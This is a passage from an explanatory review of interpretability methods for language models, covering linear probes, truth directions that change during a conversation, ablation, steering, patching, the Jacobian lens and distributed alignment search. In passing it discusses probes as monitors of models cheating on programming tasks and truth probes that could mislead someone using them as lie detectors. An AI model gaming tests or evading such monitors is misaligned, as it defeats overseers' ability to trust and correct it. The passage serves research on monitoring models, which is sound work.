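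It is also unclear whether the shared latents represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell. Tiwari and colleagues think the removal took away evidence that the statements were true, but removing a feature that only makes the model more likely to answer "True" would produce the same pattern.

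These results come from one main task and one layer of one model, and they depend on the dictionary that a particular sparse autoencoder learned. A second attempt, with a probe for cheating on programming tasks in Qwen3-8B, failed at the start because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's signal. However, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method, which traces which parts of a model contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the score could collapse it with little effect on the output, while removing those that contributed only to the output always changed what the model wrote and hardly affected the score.

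### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Further training can change the direction a probe finds. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. Probes trained on each version separated maths from trivia prompts perfectly, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, though, so one might expect its directions to keep their meaning.

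Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report that the way a model represents true and false answers may change during a conversation. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they wrote yes-or-no questions, paired each with both answers, and recorded the model's activation as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe trained on general facts learned to separate the true answers from the false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, after which the probe scored false answers above true ones.

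The probe might have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to work for both. They tested it during two long conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model discusses chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

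The new probe still ranked answers about general facts correctly, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it came to score false answers above true ones. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts, but from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras and from 86 to 36 per cent on questions about consciousness.

The reversal occurred whether Gemma had written its side of the consciousness conversation or the experimenters had replayed a script. It appeared in all the layers where the probe worked reliably. It was much weaker when the model had written a science-fiction story on a related theme. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker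 reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the other questions too unreliably for a test. The main limitation is the small number of conversations.

At the same point in the same conversation, the same direction still ranked the answers about general facts correctly. This is evidence against the model's truth feature itself having changed, because the direction would have ranked those answers incorrectly if its meaning had simply reversed from "true" to "false".

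The direction might mean something like "true according to the character now speaking". The claims about chakras would then have gone from false to true in this sense, while the direction kept its meaning. The swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories fit this reading, and Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play. The apparent reversal would then come from the observer's labels, as it did with the black and white discs. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a similar case. After a model reads that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, switching the question from one person to the other shifts the model's state in a particular direction. Changing the names leaves this direction the same, but mentioning the two people in the opposite order almost reverses it, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93. Someone who had labelled it the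 "Ruby" direction would think its meaning had flipped, but the label "the person mentioned first" would fit both cases.

The remaining possibility is that the probe was never tracking truth. Including opposite day in the training data rules out only those properties that usually accompany truth but don't on opposite day. Von Klinski and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible, because their new probe continued to separate true answers from false ones while the models, including Gemma 3 27B, played characters who believed the false ones. There seems to be a direction for what the assistant would ordinarily accept as true, and it persists under at least a short instruction to play a role. But they tested single questions rather than long conversations, and they used only facts that the assistant reliably got right, which are more settled than questions about whether a model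 is conscious.

Running their probe on the chakras conversation would help decide between these explanations. If it still ranked the answers correctly, Lampinen and colleagues' probe was probably tracking something other than truth. If both probes reversed, it is more likely that the claims had changed status for the model. Either way, Lampinen and colleagues' probe would mislead someone using it as a lie detector, because by the end of that conversation it scored false claims about chakras as more factual than true ones.

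## How to test whether the model uses a direction

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether later layers use what it reads, an experimenter has to change the activations partway through a run and see how the output changes. Experimenters usually remove a direction, add it, or copy in a value from a run on another text. A positive result supports a different claim in each case.

### Ablation, steering and patching

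Let h be the activation at some layer and token position, and let u be a direction of length 1, so that u · h is the reading along u. Ablation removes the component along u:

h′ = h − (u · h) u.

Ablation sets the activation's component along the direction to zero. Mean ablation instead sets it to its average over many texts. If the model performs worse after either change, it needed something in that component, at least on the texts tested.

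Steering adds a multiple α of a vector v:

h′ = h + αv.

If the behaviour appears when we add v, then adding v is enough to produce it, given the rest of the activation. The model may still produce the behaviour in some other way when nobody intervenes.

Patching needs two runs, for example on "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". Whole-state patching replaces the activation in one run with the activation h_s from the same place in the other:

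h′ = h_s.

If the model's verdict on the film switches, the state at that layer and position carries the effect of the changed word. But this replaces thousands of numbers at once, so it identifies a place in the network and not a direction. Directional patching copies only the reading along u:

h′ = h + (u · h_s − u · h) u.

If the verdict still switches, the component along u carries the effect.

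In the three-dimensional example from the first section, h = (3, 4, 2), u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the reading is 5. Ablation gives (0, 0, 2). Steering with 2u gives (4.2, 5.6, 2) and a reading of 7. If the reading in the other run is 1, directional patching gives (0.6, 0.8, 2).

The choice of which run to patch also affects what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses "clean" for the text on which the model shows the behaviour of interest and "corrupted" for the other text. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

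### Amnesic probing

Removal tests on probed properties go back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses properties such as parts of speech to predict words. BERT is an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a property on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left, repeating this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict the words from the stripped vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

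Before any removal, BERT identified 94 per cent of the words, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
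| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe detected whether a word started a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085), though six is a small sample.

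The result for phrases applies only to the final vectors. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have already used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 per cent for starts and 56.2 per cent for ends.

The result for grammatical dependency is weak evidence that the model uses that information. Removing it meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which destroys nearly everything in them, and random removal did almost as much damage. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This restored its accuracy after they had removed parts of speech, but raised it only to 74 per cent after they had removed dependencies, so the second removal had evidently taken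 out other information too.

### A sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied all these kinds of intervention to sentiment. They estimated a sentiment direction in small GPT-2 and Pythia models from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, placed in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible". Five methods, including difference in means and a linear probe, gave similar directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

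One ablation test used real film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and every layer lowered it to 62 per cent. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 per cent.

Directional patching also worked, but its success varied with the direction and the text. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the difference in means reversed 82 per cent of verdicts on the artificial sentences but only 17 per cent on real reviews. A direction trained to maximise the effect of patching, the kind also used for the ablation, reversed 100 per cent on the artificial sentences and 54 per cent on the reviews. A random direction reversed 0 and 0.6 per cent. These are the best results from any layer, so they somewhat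 overstate the effect. In the steering test, adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction made the continuation of an enthusiastic review steadily more negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

This is good evidence that the models use the direction, because the direction came from a handful of adjectives and still mattered on reviews by real people, while random directions had almost no effect. But it accounts for only part of how these models handle sentiment. In the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for the artificial reviews, patching only the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb reversed 58 per cent of verdicts, while patching every direction there reversed 97 per cent. Tigges and colleagues suspected that the direction could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines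 a related doubt. It keeps the event in a sentence fixed and tests whether the shift from positive to negative also depends on how the sentiment is used.

### States the model never reaches by itself

Interventions can create activations that no text would produce. For example, if the reading along u is between 3 and 7 on all ordinary texts, ablation sets it to 0, a value the later layers have never received.

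Overlapping features make this worse. In the earlier example h = au + bv, a is how much a text is about France, b is how much it is about food, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Ablating u deletes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 0.8b). A later neuron that detects France with w = (1, −0.75) then computes −0.6b, so on a text about food it registers a negative amount of France. Subtracting (w · h)u instead would leave bv, and the neuron would compute zero, but this requires knowing the detecting direction w as well as the producing direction u.

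Patching with natural values can still produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found unnatural activations in practice with several common methods, including patching along a difference in means.

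An unnatural state may be harmless, since later layers might ignore whatever is odd about it. Grant and colleagues worry about cases they call pernicious, in which the odd state activates a pathway that the model never uses on real text. The output may then change as predicted, but through the wrong mechanism.

A convenient way to spot these cases, if it works, would be to measure how far the new activation is from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, takes roughly this approach. It flags a patched activation that is more than two standard deviations from natural ones, and classes it as pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect.

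Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the state further. They then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. In tests on gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying those interventions, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded without one. The measure that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results.

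A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron in those layers back into the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This detected the planted pathways well (AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

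In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons with out-of-range activations. This makes results like the sentiment direction more credible, although the check could have missed unusual combinations of activations. In one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 per cent, but Liu and Chen had trained the direction in that test to produce the effect while preventing it from using the genuine direction.

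### Backup pathways and broad damage

An ablation can also fail to change the output even though the model normally uses the direction. Suppose two attention heads both carry the sentiment of a review to the last token, and either is enough. Corrupting one head leaves the output unchanged because the other still works, but restoring one head in a corrupted run brings back the right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review paper, compares this arrangement to an OR gate. If the model needs both heads, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Using only one kind of patching can therefore miss components that matter.

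Some backups only start working when the original fails. Tigges and colleagues mention this kind of self-repair as one reason their interventions may have missed part of the mechanism. They also found that Pythia-2.8b stores a summary of sentiment at commas. Removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 18 percentage points. In a separate test, they patched the commas and froze the model's attention patterns so that it couldn't stop attending to the altered commas and take the information from elsewhere.

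The opposite error is to mistake general damage for a specific effect. Removing random directions for comparison helps to rule this out, but it is a fairly lenient control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction estimated from data is likely to have high variance, so removing it may do more harm than removing a random direction, whatever concept it represents. A stricter control would remove a direction that has similar variance but represents an unrelated concept. It also helps to test the model on tasks that shouldn't depend on the concept, and to check which way its answers change, as in the truth-probe ablations described earlier.

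### Steering that works on average

Researchers often report steering results as averages, which can hide large variation. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of a steering vector varied widely between inputs, and that for several concepts it broke down after reasonable changes to the prompt.

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable. He tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. One question for that behaviour offers a choice between (A) 10 dollars today and (B) 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour he took 250 questions, ran the model on each question with each answer filled in, and averaged the differences between the two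 activations at layer 13. He then added this average, the steering vector, to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the gap between the scores of the two answers changed.

The steering vectors increased the target behaviour on average, but they made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 per cent for the least reliable.

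The main predictor of successful steering was whether the 250 differences pointed the same way. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and their average is short. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. In one of the hard cases, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, even though a linear probe separated them almost completely.

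Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. It would be hard to say which one was the direction the model uses for the behaviour. He concludes that many behaviours are not well represented by a single direction.

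That explanation is plausible, but the questions may also be part of the cause. In the main experiments, Braun recorded the activations at the filled-in answer, so the differences also contain whatever distinguishes "A" from "B" or "Yes" from "No". Tan and colleagues found that spurious biases could substantially affect how well steering works on a given input. But the filled-in answer can't be the whole explanation, because three of the seven kinds of training prompt ended without one, and none of the seven clearly did better than the others. Anyone claiming that a direction controls a behaviour should report how often steering with it has the opposite of the intended effect, as well as the average effect.

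### Two features for green

An intervention may have no effect because the experimenter has chosen the wrong task. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a model answering "What is the color of grass?" in one word. The researchers had decomposed the model's activations with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reconstructs MLP outputs from a large dictionary of features. Two of the features active on this prompt seemed to be about green. Both were active on the same token in similar middle layers, responded most strongly to code about the colour green, and directly raised the scores of green-related words.

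Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second left it unchanged. One might have concluded from the usual evidence that the second feature was active but unused.

The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to. They ranked the connections by weight, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together, so that the ranking reflected what happens on real text. The feature that had changed the answer connected to later features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connected to features for writing hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green and inhibited this second feature. The answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue, so the model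 did use the feature, but for a different task from the one first tested.

To see whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They gave descriptions of the features to another model, Claude Opus 4.7, and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to be the one. The score is

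(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the texts. Connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but even with all the information, Opus ranked the correct feature in a group of five between second and third on average. The size of the improvement is quite uncertain because there were only ten groups, although Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders. The grass example is more convincing than the averages because the connections led to a correct prediction about a new prompt.

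### The Jacobian lens

One can also start from effects and derive the directions from them. The Jacobian lens, the replacement for the logit lens mentioned in the first section, does this for every word in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer l, they calculate

J_l = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t.

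The derivative is a matrix that describes how a tiny change to the state at layer l and position t alters the final state at the same or a later position t′. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U turns changes in the final state into changes in word scores, which gives a ranking of words for any activation h:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)),

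where norm is the model's last normalisation step. Each row of W_U J_l is a direction for one word.

Averaging the derivative over prompts separates a direction's general meaning from the model's use of it in a particular prompt. For example, with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", making the state more spider-like raises the score of "8", so the derivative for this prompt alone would connect the spider direction to the number. Across a thousand varied prompts, such local uses should mostly average out, leaving the direction's tendency to make the model output "spider" at some point.

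The researchers found the spider direction active on this prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, they swapped it with the direction for "ant". If c_1 and c_2 are the amounts of the two directions v_1 and v_2 that best fit the activation, the swap is

h′ = h + (c_2 − c_1)(v_1 − v_2).

Swapping in the ant direction while leaving the rest of the activation the same changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that, like this one, required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves, so it is unlikely that the swap worked only because the ant direction contained some of the direction for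 "6".

The swaps use the same vectors to read from the activation and to write to it. However, a row of W_U J_l is by construction a detecting direction, because its dot product with a small change in the activation predicts how that change affects a word's score. Yao and colleagues criticise adding such a direction to the activation. The swaps show that this often works, but not that these are the best directions to add.

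Another experiment compared the lens with ordinary probes. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each unstated concept and split it into a combination of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent of trials, and on only 6 per cent when they held the concept's lens readings fixed, so most of what the probe picked up had little effect on these answers.

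The lens directions also connect unusually strongly to the model's weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block's output was about ten times larger for a lens direction than for a random direction of the same length. The output vectors of individual neurons produced about the same size of output as random directions. A small set of attention heads also copied lens directions between positions more faithfully than any heads copied the comparison sets. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads changed the model's next-word prediction at only 5 per cent of positions, but the model then reported a concept injected into its activations in 9 per cent of trials, down from 54 per cent.

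They interpret this as evidence that many parts of the model share these directions. But some of the effect is expected from the method, because the lens selects directions with a large effect on the final state, and a direction can have a large effect if the next MLP block amplifies it. The injection result is less open to this objection, because switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the reports.

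The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across a band of layers to find out what the model needs them for. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so as to disrupt its reasoning and not its choice of output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, grammar judgements, finding answers in a passage and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

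The model could still classify sentiment in this experiment, which doesn't conflict with the earlier ablation results. Tigges and colleagues removed a direction for sentiment itself, while this experiment removed directions for individual words and exempted the likely answers. A model can also use the same information in more than one form. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

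The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. The researchers can't interpret some readings or predict which tasks will depend on these directions. They also don't know whether the noise in early layers comes from the model or the lens, and the same uncertainty applies to the failed swaps. Most of those failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly active, and swaps between number words did particularly badly. The model may handle small numbers without such directions, or it may use directions that the lens doesn't find.

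## How a learned direction can create an effect the model does not produce

Most of the interventions described so far used a direction already found with a probe, an average or a lens. Researchers can also train the direction itself so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Tigges and colleagues found their most effective sentiment direction this way. Training often finds a direction that works, but that direction may change the output through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

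### Distributed alignment search

The standard method is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. It starts from a hypothesis about how the model does a task, written as a small algorithm. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, record in a variable whether there is a one to carry, and use that variable when it adds the tens digits. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64, which has a carry, but replace the carry variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has none, it returns 81 instead of 91. If the model also stores the carry as a variable, copying the right part of its activation from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should make it answer 81 too.

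To find that part, the method multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates with those from the other run, and rotates back before the model continues. With k = 1, this is directional patching along the first row of R. Gradient descent adjusts R over many pairs of inputs to make the patched model more likely to give the algorithm's answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the same answer as the algorithm with its variable replaced. Under a theory called causal abstraction, researchers take a high score as evidence that the model implements the algorithm (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*).

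### A patch through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. The network takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x), followed by output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x but does not affect the output. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so the output is always x. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1.

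| What we copy | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole state | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, the reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 1/√2 in one run and 3/√2 in the other. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to the state. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which is what the network returns for an input of 3. Copying only the first unit doesn't change the output because the output doesn't depend on that unit, and copying only the second has no effect because its value is the same in both runs. Patching along a direction that combines them changes the output because it uses the difference in the first unit to change the second.

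Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of a "real" direction in this small network is artificial. We can describe the same hidden state with a different set of perpendicular axes, in which (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the number, (1, −1, 2) is the unconnected axis and (1, −1, −1) is the silent one. We need to know more about how the network works to call a direction an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues studied a task that earlier work had traced through GPT-2 Small. After reading that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave some milk to someone not yet named, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. The earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this record to attend to the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes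 almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in the space of that block's 3,072 neurons that represents the name's position. Because the block's output has only 768 dimensions, changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the rest of the model.

Patching along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, measured by the gap between the two names' scores. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output cut the reduction to 13.5 per cent. Copying the activations of all 3,072 neurons increased the preference by 8 per cent. Even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers, there was a direction with a stronger effect. The learned patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2 per cent of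 cases, but it still had far more effect than expected from a block that barely takes part in the task.

The same method gave a much more convincing result in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along the direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. Patching along only the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads can read still reduced it by 127.5 per cent. The full direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues think that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion because the state already contains everything earlier layers have written at that position, whereas an MLP block is easy to bypass.

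The problem also affects claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in MLP blocks so that patching activations along them made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that does not affect the block's output. They also showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common method of editing facts by changing one block's weights. This may explain why such edits can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

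### Whether using a silent pathway is a fault

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of distributed alignment search, argue in a published reply that a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so having an unconnected part does not make a direction an illusion. In the three-unit network, for example, the input moves the state along (1, 0, 1), and half of that movement is in the first unit, which is not connected to the output. Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 still gives (3, 0, 3), the same result as copying the whole state, so the effect is not an illusion.

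This is a good objection to treating an unconnected part as proof of a fault, but Makelov and colleagues have further evidence. Removing the first unit from (1, 0, 1) leaves the third unit, and the patch still works. Removing it from (1, 1, 0) leaves the second unit, and the patch does nothing. The learned direction in GPT-2's MLP block behaved much more like the second case, and copying the whole block didn't have the predicted effect either.

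The remaining disagreement is partly about what we want to know. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A patch through a silent pathway does show what the model's weights would do in a state the model doesn't normally reach. That may be all someone needs to know to control the model, but it is poor evidence about how the model chooses between Mary and John on ordinary text.

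### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In both of Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, copying one learned direction had a larger effect than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that this is common, and explain it with a short calculation. Let Δ be the difference between the states in the two runs, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which shows how strongly the score responds to a change in each coordinate. If the response is roughly linear, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by

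(w · d)(d · Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the score responds, and the second is how far the patch moves the state. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions combined move the score the opposite way.

In the three-unit network, Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1), so copying the whole state raises the output by 2. Copying only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also raises it by 2, as does copying only the third unit. Copying only the component along the remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, lowers it by 2. Because the network is exactly linear, these three effects add up to the total of 2.

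The direction halfway between w and Δ, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), has the largest effect. Patching along it from x = 3 into x = 1 gives an output of 5.16, well beyond what the network returns for either input. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. Here θ is about 72 degrees, so the ratio is 2.08. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state of real language models on tasks with two possible answers, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3.

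Distributed alignment search usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. Training therefore tends to find directions whose effect exceeds that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state must have exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. The trained direction had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state. They then trained again from the same starting directions and changed only the objective, penalising effects larger or smaller than that of the whole state. The median difference from the whole-state effect was then 3 per cent.

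Inside six of the smaller models, the directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. They also changed the output at 4,300 sites where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. The effects at these 4,300 sites were mostly small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the whole input. Training the directions to match the whole-state effect at their own site instead brought them close to it, but they still overshot when trained to match the effect of changing the whole input.

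Patching a trained direction can have a much larger effect than patching the whole state at the same site. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and has to complete a conclusion about the film. Swapping the whole layer 10 state at the word "cherished" between a positive and a negative review had about a tenth of the effect of switching the whole review. Patching the trained direction there had 86 per cent of the effect of switching the review, but only 9 per cent when Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the later attention patterns. The patch had worked mainly by changing where later positions attended. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the trained direction's excess effect over whole-state patching.

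### Published scores and a proposed check

Published results show similar excesses. CausalGym, a benchmark by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, ranks methods on 29 grammatical tasks by how strongly their patches change the output, and distributed alignment search ranks first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided its scores by those for copying the whole state and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. They also found that an error in the released code swaps the token positions of the two runs, affecting 19 of the tasks. Correcting it improved several other methods, but distributed alignment search still scored higher than copying the whole state on all 19 tasks at the five sizes they re-ran.

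The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues reported in Pythia-1.4b is a less certain case. It scored 109.8 per cent, where copying the whole state scores 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 per cent, but their uncertainty range was 85.0 to 137.4, so the direction may not score higher than copying the whole state.

A direction may have a larger effect than the whole state because the method has correctly isolated one feature, while the state also contains a second feature that pushes the output the other way. In CausalGym's tests of number agreement, for example, the second feature might come from the nouns, since the two sentences have different nouns ("senators" and "minister") as well as different grammatical numbers. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number, and the excess remained about the same size. They accept that this does not rule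 out some other feature that always accompanies the plural.

They propose the following check for anyone reporting a learned effect:

- Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger value.
- Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the training objective instead of counting it as stronger evidence about the site.
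- If the whole state has no positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The check needs only a few extra runs of the model and would have exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2. But as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, it measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. The misleading direction in the three-unit network passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7 per cent against 123.6. For the same reason, training a direction to match the whole-state effect removes the excess but doesn't establish that the direction represents the intended variable.

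### Parasite features

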